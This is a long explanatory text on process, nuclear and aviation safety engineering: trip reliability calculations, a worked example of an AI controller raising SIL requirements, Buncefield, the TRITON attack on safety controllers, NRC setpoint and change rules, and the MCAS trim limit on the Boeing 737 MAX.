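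### Calculating how reliable the trip must be

Many plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable a trip must be. The analyst takes one accident, estimates how often something could start it, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each of the other layers of protection fails. The result is how often the accident would happen without the trip. Dividing the tolerable frequency by this figure gives the trip's maximum allowed failure probability.

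A layer counts only if it can detect the problem, decide what to do and act in time, without relying on anything that has already failed. The operator must also be able to check that it still works. A high-level alarm alone does not qualify, because a person or a device still has to close a valve.

Suppose a controller fails once every ten years and lets a reactor overheat. An alarm sounds, but the operator fails to stop the reaction one time in ten. People are close enough to be killed 30% of the time. Without a trip, the frequency of a fatal accident is:

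0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 a year, or one in about 330 years

If the company tolerates one such accident in 100,000 years, the trip's probability of failing when needed can be at most 0.00001 / 0.003 = 0.0033, which is within the SIL 2 band.

The grade alone is not enough to specify a trip. A trip with a failure probability of 0.008 is also within SIL 2, but would allow a fatal accident every 42,000 years. The trip described earlier, with one hidden fault in 200 years, meets the target if it is tested every year but misses it if it is tested every two years, though it stays within SIL 2.

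The tolerable frequency is a judgement about acceptable risk. In the Leadership Group's table for British fuel sites, a single accident scenario that would kill one person is "broadly acceptable" if its expected frequency is less than once in 100,000 years. The threshold is once in a million years for two to ten deaths and once in ten million years for 11 to 50. A company may still operate above these thresholds if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the overheated reactor in the example could kill five people and the company chose the "broadly acceptable" threshold, the trip would need SIL 3.

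Analysts can also miss causes. HSE reviewed a sample of these analyses and found that the lists of starting events were incomplete, so companies may have underestimated how often they would need their trips. Human error is easy to underestimate. In an example from the Leadership Group, a weekly task with a 1% chance of a particular mistake each time produces 0.52 mistakes a year. That is more than five times the controller's failure rate in the reactor example.

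The 30% figure for people nearby may also be too low, because an accident can attract people. If staff have to investigate a suspected leak, more of them may be present when the vapour ignites than the yearly average suggests. If somebody were always present, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which is at the boundary of SIL 3.

### The same reactor with an AI controller

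Now suppose the company installs an AI controller that saves energy but loses control of the reactor once a year. Nothing else changes.

| | Original controller | AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Control failures a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operator fails to stop the reaction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| People nearby | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fatal accidents a year without a trip | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Highest failure probability for the trip | 0.0033 | 0.00033 |
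| Required grade | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

The existing trip is no longer good enough, although nobody has changed it or its trip value. If it only just met the old target, the company can now expect one fatal accident every 10,000 years instead of one every 100,000.

The company could build a SIL 3 trip, which usually needs redundant sensors and valves, or add another independent protection layer. If a relief valve that fails one time in a hundred can prevent the accident by itself, the instrumented trip is allowed to fail on up to 3.3% of demands, which is within SIL 1. The company could also improve the controller, but the standard limits how much risk reduction it can claim for this.

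A company that adopts a learned controller, as one has already done for a distillation column, may not know how often the controller will fail. The first edition of the standard (IEC, 2003) requires operators to compare the actual number of demands on a safety function with the number assumed in the risk assessment, but this comparison can take years. A controller that fails once a year on average has a 37% chance of no failures in its first year, so a trial year without failures does not justify keeping the SIL 2 trip. Two failures in that year would be strong evidence against a claimed rate of one in ten years, because a controller with that rate would fail at least twice in a year less than 1% of the time.

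### Caps on the credit for ordinary controls

The limit of one dangerous failure in about eleven years applies to an ordinary control system however good its record, and it covers any operator who takes part in the control. The reactor's original controller, with one failure in ten years, is close to this limit.

The Leadership Group explains that companies may review minor changes to ordinary control software less strictly than changes to a safety system. A good record may therefore belong to a version of the software that the plant no longer runs. This problem applies strongly to AI controllers, because each round of retraining can change how they behave.

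To claim fewer failures, the company has to design and manage the controller under the safety standard. On the *Functional Safety Podcast*, Ed Marszal of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, which produces the podcast, discusses how an optimistic claim of this kind turns a control loop into a SIL 1 safety system. A neural network would be hard to qualify this way because its designers cannot specify in advance what it will do in every condition. According to the IEC, a draft third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, clarifies how the standard's scope applies to AI software.

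Control systems can also provide protection, for example by closing a valve when the liquid level is high. A company may credit each of these protection layers with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* explains that a company may count one layer from the control system if that system started the event, and two if it did not. Kenexis adds that a backup controller on hot standby does not count as redundancy for this purpose.

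To take credit for even one layer, the company needs evidence that the original failure would not disable it. Suppose the AI controller in the example runs on the same computer that produces the alarm, and the company cannot show that the two are sufficiently independent. Under the cautious approach, the company then takes no credit for the alarm. The frequency of fatal accidents without a trip rises to 0.3 a year, so the trip would need a failure probability of 0.000033, which is SIL 4.

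The 2016 edition also requires further analysis when instruments and controls together have to reduce a risk 10,000-fold or more, Kenexis reports. The alarm and the trip together reduce the risk 3,000-fold with the original controller but must reduce it 30,000-fold with the AI controller, so the company would have to consider whether it could make the process less dangerous or use more varied kinds of protection.

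### How many alarms one operator can handle

HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail one time in ten, and a company may not claim a lower failure rate for an ordinary alarm. To claim a lower rate, the company must treat the alarm and the operator together as a SIL 1 safety function and have a specialist estimate how often people fail at each step of the response.

Even the one-in-ten figure applies only under certain conditions. The Leadership Group expects somebody to be present at all times, with written instructions and regular practice. The alarm must stand out from the others and must not rely on the sensor whose failure started the event. If an operator's mistake started it, the simplest approach is to give no credit for that person's response to the alarm.

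The time each response takes limits how many alarms an operator can handle. An operator who needs five minutes for each alarm, as in the earlier fuel-tank example, can handle at most twelve an hour, and only if each arrives after the last is finished. At ten minutes each, the maximum is six.

Real alarms arrive irregularly, so the practical number is lower. If they arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, and each takes five minutes to handle, there is a 39% chance that another will arrive before the operator has finished with the first. At one an hour, the chance is 8%. The load is worst during an emergency, when one failed pump can cause low flow, low pressure and high temperature within seconds. The one-in-ten figure is least reliable when several things go wrong together. The Leadership Group refers companies designing alarm systems to EEMUA 191, a guide from an association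 of equipment users.

### Switching a trip off

Technicians sometimes need to switch off part of a trip, for example to replace a sensor while the plant runs. Engineers call this a bypass or an override. Control Global reports that the 2016 edition added specific requirements for managing bypasses during operation and maintenance.

The Leadership Group advises against any override while a fuel tank is filling. If the company considers one necessary, it must first assess the risk and identify other protective measures. An authorised person signs for the override and sets a time limit. The control room shows that the override is active, for instance with an alarm, and each shift tells the next about it. The company sets a deadline for reviewing the override and audits the procedure.

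These rules allow an override on an input, such as one sensor, but never on an output. With two-out-of-three voting, the other two sensors can still protect the plant while a technician works on the third. An output override holds the valve open, so no sensor can trip the plant.

The reliability target implies a maximum bypass duration, although the guidance does not give a single maximum for all plants. A failure probability of 0.0033 corresponds to 29 hours without protection in a year. If hidden faults account for 0.0025, only about 7 hours remain for bypasses. The SIL 3 target for the AI-controlled reactor allows less than 3 hours a year, even if the trip never breaks. These figures assume that nothing replaces the bypassed trip, so a company that provides equally good temporary protection can justify a longer bypass.

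A signature adds little protection if the person signing relies on what the technician says. The Leadership Group warns that checks by a second person often reduce risk less than companies expect. The checker may trust an experienced colleague, and the colleague may take less care because somebody else will check. Going to the tank to confirm which sensor is off is a better check than signing a form in the office.

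### Buncefield, 2005

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire on 11 December 2005 happened after a tank's gauge and its independent trip both failed. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites, describes how this happened.

Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since the previous evening. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the control room's display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the stuck gauge, so none sounded. In a layer of protection analysis, these alarms would not have counted as protection against a gauge failure.

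The petrol began to overflow at 5:37, about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. Staff would have had time to stop the flow if they had known about the fault. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 6:01, probably because of a spark from a firewater pump that started when somebody raised the alarm. The fire lasted five days. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday.

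The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. To test it, technicians raised a lever to simulate a full tank, then returned the lever to the horizontal position, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. The lever had a lower position, meant only for tanks that used this type of switch to detect low levels. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch.

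The maintenance contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. After a test, they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The test could not have revealed this, because the lever moved to the wrong position after the switch had passed. This was equivalent to a bypass with no signature, no time limit and no warning in the control room. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

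The contractor had installed this switch in July 2004 to replace a broken one. The site's safety report required a formal review of changes to critical equipment, but nobody carried one out. Under the IEC standard, a company may skip such a review only when it replaces a part with an equivalent one. Reviewers could have asked what had changed about the padlock and whether the test instructions were still correct.

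The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year, which is 500 times the controller failure rate in the reactor example. Supervisors often cleared the fault by raising the gauge and letting it settle again. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

The way the depot operated also made the alarms less useful. Supervisors relied on them to decide when to stop filling, and when space was short they sometimes filled a tank past its highest gauge alarm. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarms differently. Supervisors could view only one tank fully at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors knowing, which reduced the time left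 to react.

Anybody in the control room could change the alarm settings, so the site had no effective control over who moved these limits. The COMAH Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident. The screen also showed a red emergency stop button that had never been connected, and some supervisors did not know this.

Courts convicted five companies. Total, which ran the site from day to day, was fined £2.6 million, and the switch's manufacturer and the maintenance contractor were fined £1,000 each. The judge said the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency than with cost cutting.

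### The 2017 attack on safety controllers

Layer of protection analysis treats the layers as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities of failure. An attacker who can reach both the control system and the trip can defeat them together, and no failure rate measures how likely this is.

In 2017, attackers moved from the office network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia into its operational network and then its safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). They installed malware that gave them remote control of the plant's Schneider Electric safety controllers. They could then have stopped the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency.

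The plant shut down automatically instead, because errors in the attackers' software caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected. Investigators found the attackers only when they looked into the shutdown. The controllers were designed to stop the process when they had an internal fault, which helped, but the plant also depended on the attackers' mistakes. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment against one of the institute's employees.

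According to a US government advisory reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, the attack software required unrestricted access to the safety network and a physical key switch on the controller set to the position that allows programming. Isolating the network would have blocked the remote route, and turning the key to the normal position would have stopped the software from working even if the attackers had reached the controller.

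The FBI advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks and the controllers in locked cabinets. The computers that engineers use to program the controllers should connect only to the safety network. Operators should control who may turn the key, audit the keys regularly, and set an alarm to go off whenever a controller is in programming mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also tells them to remove the key and store it securely. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

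The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment, which Kenexis describes as extending the analysis to deliberate attacks. The FBI's advice suggests a one-way connection for an AI controller that needs to know whether a trip has operated. Data can leave the safety system through this connection, but nobody can use it to send back a new trip value.

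## Nuclear reactors: calculating a trip setting and deciding which changes need the regulator

A chemical company largely decides for itself how reliable a trip must be and who may switch it off. The operator of an American nuclear plant has less freedom. Many of the plant's limits are part of its operating licence, and the operator cannot change them without the consent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Federal regulations also specify who must act when a limit fails and who may allow the reactor to restart.

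The main rules are in two sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.36 covers the limits in the licence, which the NRC calls technical specifications. Section 50.59 covers which changes companies may make without asking the NRC first.

### From the safety limit to the number in the instrument

Under the regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR), a safety limit bounds an important process variable, such as pressure, to protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping. The automatic trip must correct the problem before the process passes that limit, so engineers start from the safety limit and work down to a trip setting.

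As an illustration, suppose a reactor normally runs at a pressure of 2,250 pounds per square inch (psi), about 155 times atmospheric pressure, and has a safety limit of 2,500 psi.

As in the fuel-tank example, the first deduction is for response time. If the worst event in the plant's safety analysis raises the pressure by 50 psi a second, and the trip takes two seconds to insert the control rods and stop the rise, the pressure climbs another 100 psi after the trip begins. The trip must therefore begin by 2,400 psi. Engineers call this value the analytical limit because the safety analysis assumes that protection starts there.

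The second deduction is for instrument error. If the sensor reads 20 psi too low, a trip set at 2,400 psi acts at a true pressure of 2,420. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses a method for this calculation from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The guide is not compulsory, so a company may use another method that it can justify. ISA lists the 2018 edition of its standard as reaffirmed in 2025.

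Suppose the instrument has three random errors that are independent of one another: 10 psi from the sensor's own inaccuracy, 15 psi from changes in room temperature, and 8 psi from drift between calibrations. Independent errors seldom all reach their worst values in the same direction at once, so engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(10² + 15² + 8²) = √389 = 19.7 psi

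The instrument also has a bias of 5 psi. Because this error always pushes the reading the same way, engineers add it in full, for a total of 24.7 psi. They subtract this from 2,400 psi and round the result, 2,375.3, down to 2,375 psi. This is the limiting trip setpoint, the highest setting that still protects the analytical limit.

Adding all four errors directly would give 38 psi and a setting of 2,362. The square-root method allows a setting 13 psi higher, but only if the errors are independent. If warm weather caused both the 10 psi and the 15 psi errors, engineers would have to add those two first, which would raise the total to 31.2 psi and lower the setting to 2,368. The largest error has by far the largest effect on the setting. Halving the 15 psi error would raise the permitted setting by about 5 psi, while halving the 8 psi error would raise it by only about 1 psi.

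The ISA standard requires each random error term to cover the true error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. The confidence level accounts for the limited number of measurements behind the estimate. If a company has too little data for statistics, it must choose a value large enough to bound the error and document its reasons.

At a 95% figure, one instrument has about a 2.5% chance of reading so low that it trips late, if errors are equally likely in both directions. Reactors have several instruments, which makes a late trip less likely. NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, a specification for one plant, describes four channels that monitor selected conditions. If two of the four must agree to trip the reactor, the trip is late only when at least three read too low, which happens about once in 16,000 times if their errors are independent. A hot room that affects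 all four sensors would make a late trip much more likely.

Finally, the company enters a value somewhat below the limiting setpoint, for example 2,360 psi, because a technician cannot adjust an instrument perfectly.

| Value | Pressure | What separates it from the value above |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 2,500 psi | |
| Analytical limit | 2,400 psi | rise in pressure during the response time |
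| Limiting trip setpoint | 2,375 psi | instrument errors |
| Value entered | 2,360 psi | extra margin |
| Normal operation | 2,250 psi | room for ordinary variation |

Values from the safety analysis go directly into the licence. In an example from an NRC training text, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, and the technical specification sets the same limit. Once the Commission approves the specifications, they become an attachment to the operating licence.

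### Drift and calibration tests

An instrument's reading drifts slowly away from the true value between calibrations. NRC staff and the industry have long discussed how to estimate this drift when the time between calibrations is longer than the period in the manufacturer's specification. In one example from the guide, the manufacturer quotes a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range every six months, but the plant calibrates it only every 24 months.

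If the range is 1,600 psi, the quoted drift is 4 psi per period. If the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction, the drift over four periods adds up to 16 psi. If each period's drift is independent of the one before, the square-root method gives 8 psi, the figure in the calculation above. Using 16 psi instead lowers the limiting setpoint from 2,375 to 2,370.

A larger estimate is safer for calculating the trip setting because it leaves more room for error. But using it to decide how much drift a test may reveal before somebody investigates could hide a failing instrument, so a smaller estimate is safer there. The ISA standard makes this distinction explicitly, and an engineer following it could use 16 psi for the setting and 8 psi for the test.

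With an 8 psi allowance, technicians expect the trip to act between 2,352 and 2,368 psi. If they find it acting at 2,365 psi, they adjust it to within a narrower band around 2,360 psi and put it back into service. If they find it outside the expected band, they must immediately evaluate whether it is working as it should, before returning it to service. If it is not, the company follows its corrective action programme, its technical specifications, or both.

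This applies in both directions. An instrument that tripped at 2,345 psi would have shut the reactor down earlier than necessary, which is safe in itself. But it has drifted almost twice as far as the calculation allows, so the engineers no longer have good reason to expect its next drift to be smaller or in the same direction.

Older plants often lacked this check. The values in their licences were not based on a consistent analysis of how far an instrument's reading might be wrong. When companies introduced formal calculations, they found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with the results, so a correct calculation did not guarantee that technicians would enter the right number.

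### When a trip fails or the reactor passes its safety limit

Section 50.36 requires a stronger response the closer the plant has come to damage.

The mildest case is a limiting condition for operation, which is the lowest level of equipment performance the plant needs to run safely. If too few instrument channels are working, for example, the company must either shut down the reactor or follow a remedy in its specifications until it meets the condition again. The NRC approved the remedy in advance, so the company can act without waiting for it.

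If the company finds during operation that an automatic safety system does not work as required, it must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting down. It must notify the NRC, find the cause, and record why its fix should prevent a repeat. The regulation leaves the company some judgement because a reactor with one faulty trip may still have other protection.

If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down, which needs no approval. It must also notify the NRC, review what happened, and get the Commission's authorisation before restarting.

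Under the same section, plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel must also shut down the affected process or take other specified action after exceeding a safety limit, unless this would reduce the margin of safety further. The regulation contains no such exception for reactors. However, a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown, so keeping the reactor safe also requires cooling.

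The specifications also limit the conditions under which an accident might start. If the safety analysis assumes that an accident begins at no more than a certain pressure, that pressure needs its own limiting condition. A company therefore cannot run the reactor just below the trip setting merely because the trip still works.

### Which changes the plant may make itself

The NRC does not review every new valve or rewritten procedure. Under section 50.59, the company compares each proposed change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents.

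Any change to the technical specifications needs a licence amendment, however harmless. For other changes, eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight criteria. If a change meets any of them, the company must obtain an amendment before making it.

In the first of two examples, a company replaces a pressure sensor with a newer model of the same kind. The new sensor responds as quickly and is at least as reliable, and its random error is 8 psi instead of 10. The company does not change the trip setting.

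In the second, a plant has four water-supply valves, each with its own controller. The plant's safety report treats the valves as important to safety and analyses what happens if one closes by mistake. The company wants to replace the four controllers with one computer, and a software fault could then close all four valves at once.

| Would the change: | New sensor | One computer for four valves |
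|---|---|---|
| make a known accident more than minimally more frequent? | No | Depends on how often the computer fails |
| make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely? | No | Depends on the same figure |
| make a known accident's consequences more than minimally worse? | No | Unknown until somebody analyses it |
| make a known malfunction's consequences more than minimally worse? | No | Unknown until somebody analyses it |
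| make a different type of accident possible? | No | Possibly |
| make possible a malfunction with a different result? | No | Yes, all four valves could close |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release? | No | Unknown until somebody analyses it |
| depart from the report's methods of analysis? | No | No, if the company keeps the same methods |

The company may install the sensor without asking the NRC, but it needs an amendment for the computer because a "yes" to any one of the questions requires one. If the report had already included an analysis of the loss of all four valves, the answer to the sixth question might have been "no". The company would need the amendment even if the computer failed less often than the old controllers.

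Suppose the company then wants to use the better sensor to raise its trip setting. Its smaller error would raise the limiting setpoint from 2,375 to 2,376 psi. If the licence contains the figure 2,375, this change needs an amendment, although replacing the sensor did not.

A company can avoid repeated amendments of this kind by adopting a setpoint control programme, which moves the trip values out of the technical specifications. The NRC first reviews and accepts the calculation method. The company may then use that method to recalculate its settings without a new amendment each time, but the NRC keeps authority over the method.

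The eighth criterion restricts changes to the calculations themselves. A company may alter part of a method only if the results are conservative or "essentially the same", and may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose. A comment on draft guidance published by the NRC gives an example of "essentially the same" results, in which an old method was moved from a mainframe to a workstation and the results always differed by less than 1%, within the calculation's margin of error.

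Companies apply the criteria themselves, so the NRC may learn of a wrong decision only afterwards. They must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. They must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

Small changes can also add up. The regulation treats the safety report as including earlier changes, so each new change is compared with the plant as already altered. Ten changes that each raised an accident's frequency by 2% would together raise it by 22%. The eight criteria set no numerical cap on this total, though the limits in the technical specifications still apply.

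### The cost of asking first and the revisions of 2025 and 2026

Critics say that controlling changes this way is slow and costly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said its July 2026 proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The proposal draws on experience from building two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where some of the design changes that needed approval may not have been important to safety.

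The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, argues that section 50.59 can give companies a reason to keep using older computer models of reactors. These models have improved greatly since the NRC adopted the present criteria in 1999, but under the eighth criterion a company may need an amendment before it can use a better one. The draft analysis estimates total savings of $1.86 billion for the NRC and the industry, or $802 million at a 7% discount rate. Those figures cover all 17 measures in the package, so they do not show how much the review of plant changes costs.

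The proposal would change section 50.59 so that a company could use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal under the first two criteria. The main figures would be how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged and how often a large, early release of radioactive material is likely to follow. The company would also have to preserve its safety margins and independent layers of protection. The other six criteria would remain, so the shared valve computer would still need an amendment.

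Companies could also change their methods of analysis without prior approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking models and measuring their uncertainty. As with the setpoint control programme, the NRC would review the process once instead of every result.

These changes are not yet law. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the public had until 31 August to comment. Nieh told Power Magazine that the NRC was aiming for a Commission review of the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In July 2026 the government's unofficial online text still showed that both sections were last amended in December 2024. The proposal's summary lists no change to section 50.36, but the proposal would let companies depart from the NRC's general design criteria without a formal exemption. One of those criteria requires a protection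 system that acts before the fuel exceeds its design limits.

The NRC has already changed parts of the procedure for approving licence amendments. A rule published on 3 November 2026 generally sets a 12-month schedule for contested cases, National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports. Some simpler amendments, including those that follow approved industry templates, qualify for a faster track, which The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) puts at six months. The rule does not change the safety standards for a licence.

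Another rule, published two weeks later, removes wording that allowed the NRC to refer amendments to its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The Commission could still ask the committee to review a particular case.

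Designers of new reactors can also use Part 53, which the NRC approved in March 2026 and which K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a voluntary alternative licensing route. It has its own criteria for changes. An excerpt on CustomsMobile shows that a company using this route needs approval to downgrade safety-related equipment or to weaken the plant's layers of protection more than minimally.

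Defenders of prior approval reply that an independent reviewer may catch what a company under schedule pressure has missed. The history of section 50.59 partly supports them. The NRC wrote the present criteria because companies had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. In a comment on the July proposal, posted by McGuire, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed greater efficiency but asked the NRC to keep guardrails in place.

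Faster review also requires experienced reviewers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. If so, shorter deadlines could make reviews less thorough even where the standards stay the same.

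The complaint about cost is most convincing for methods of calculation, where waiting for approval can keep a more accurate model out of use. It is weaker for changes like the shared valve computer, where the company needs an amendment and so has to analyse an event that its safety report had never covered.

### Regulators on AI in reactor control

The NRC considers its existing regulatory framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas may need clearer guidance. It began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. Its recent web pages call AI systems "super intelligence", which the NRC says is because of an executive order of 29 September 2026.

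Some of the gaps matter for control. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides on safety-related software were adequate for AI but might need supplementing. Another gap concerned training and human factors. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official calls the regulations flexible enough to adapt, but says the matter becomes "more nuanced" when someone must verify that an AI system is explainable.

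A commentator on Fierce Network thinks the NRC's position has shifted, because the agency now funds research on how to verify AI and assess systems that adapt. The commentator reads this as an admission that AI behaves and fails differently from conventional software. The two positions are compatible, because a general rule can cover a new technology before anybody knows how to show that it complies.

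In 2024 the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, which they state is neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper discusses managing an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The regulators also call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow and methodical way of making changes (quoted in MeriTalk).

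Much of the regulators' practical work concerns AI that analyses documents or monitors plants. The NRC is working with French and German bodies on software that analyses written reports of plant events. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international trial exercise on AI that monitors a plant in real time. The risk with a monitor is that it can mislead an operator, whereas an AI controller can move a valve before anybody has looked at its output.

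If the existing rules apply, a learned controller has to pass the same tests as the valve computer. Section 50.59 defines a change broadly enough to include a new method of controlling a safety-relevant function. On that reading, a company that retrains the controller in a way that affects such a function would have to evaluate the new version before using it. A controller that keeps learning while the reactor runs could change faster than anyone could write the evaluations, so the company would probably have to keep the network's parameters constant between evaluations.

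A learned controller could also invalidate the trip calculation, which set the analytical limit at 2,400 psi by assuming that the pressure rises by no more than 50 psi a second. If the controller could move several valves in a combination that raised the pressure by 75 psi a second, it would reach 2,550 psi before the trip took effect, 50 psi above the safety limit, even with a perfectly calibrated instrument. The company would have to either show that the controller cannot cause such a rise, for example by limiting how fast the valves can move, or repeat the safety analysis and lower the trip setting.

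## Boeing 737 MAX: a limit on automatic trim that was raised during development

Boeing raised the limit on automatic trim in the flight software of its 737 MAX airliner in March 2016, a year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft. It did not update some of the certification documents that described the limit. False sensor readings later caused the software to push down the noses of two airliners. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

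The software function is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

### What MCAS did to the tail

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing on an airliner's tail. Pilots use the control column to move the elevator, a flap on the stabiliser's rear edge. They can also trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. A badly trimmed stabiliser can overpower the elevator.

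The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In tight turns and near a stall, the engines made the control column easier to pull than regulations allow. The FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service explains that Boeing chose to correct this with software, called MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, which made the column feel heavier. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

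MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Its authority limit, the furthest it could move the stabiliser in one activation, was 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about 9.3 seconds to reach. At higher speeds the same movement has more effect, so the limit was smaller.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, which took 2.2 seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the limit was raised. MCAS was originally meant to act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights seldom meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail is less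 effective when air flows over it more slowly.

Boeing therefore had an aerodynamic reason to raise the limit. But a mistaken activation could now move the stabiliser four times as far, and Boeing did not fully reassess that risk. Its hazard analysis rated unintended MCAS movement as "major" in normal flight. According to the Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

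A later joint review of the certification by the FAA and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some related documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. Boeing revised its internal requirements for MCAS, but the passage on slow pilot reactions barely changed from 2015 to 2018.

Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a modification of the existing speed trim function that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. Both accounts can be true, since the joint review concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments,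 and nobody could easily see what the whole system might do.

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

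The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. At first it kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft that March. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

### Why a limit on each activation did not limit the total

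The 2.5-degree limit applied to one activation, and MCAS could activate again. If a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser once and stopped. When the pilot used the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up, releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by a fixed amount, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved.

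Suppose that a pilot trims back 1.5 degrees after each activation of 2.5 degrees:

| Activation | Total nose-down movement after MCAS acts | After the pilot trims back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° | 1.0° |
| 2 | 3.5° | 2.0° |
| 3 | 4.5° | 3.0° |
| 4 | 5.5° | 4.0° |

Each command is within the limit, but the stabiliser ends each cycle one degree further out. If the pilot restores r degrees each time, the total after n activations is n × (2.5 − r) degrees. The software did not limit the number of activations, so the total was bounded only if the pilot fully reversed each one or used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. Twenty small increases in a hot-water tank's setpoint can add up in the same way, but on the MAX the pilot's correction also triggered the next activation.

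On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. A full movement and the five-second wait take about 14 seconds, so the pilots had little time between activations. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times. In a simulator, investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

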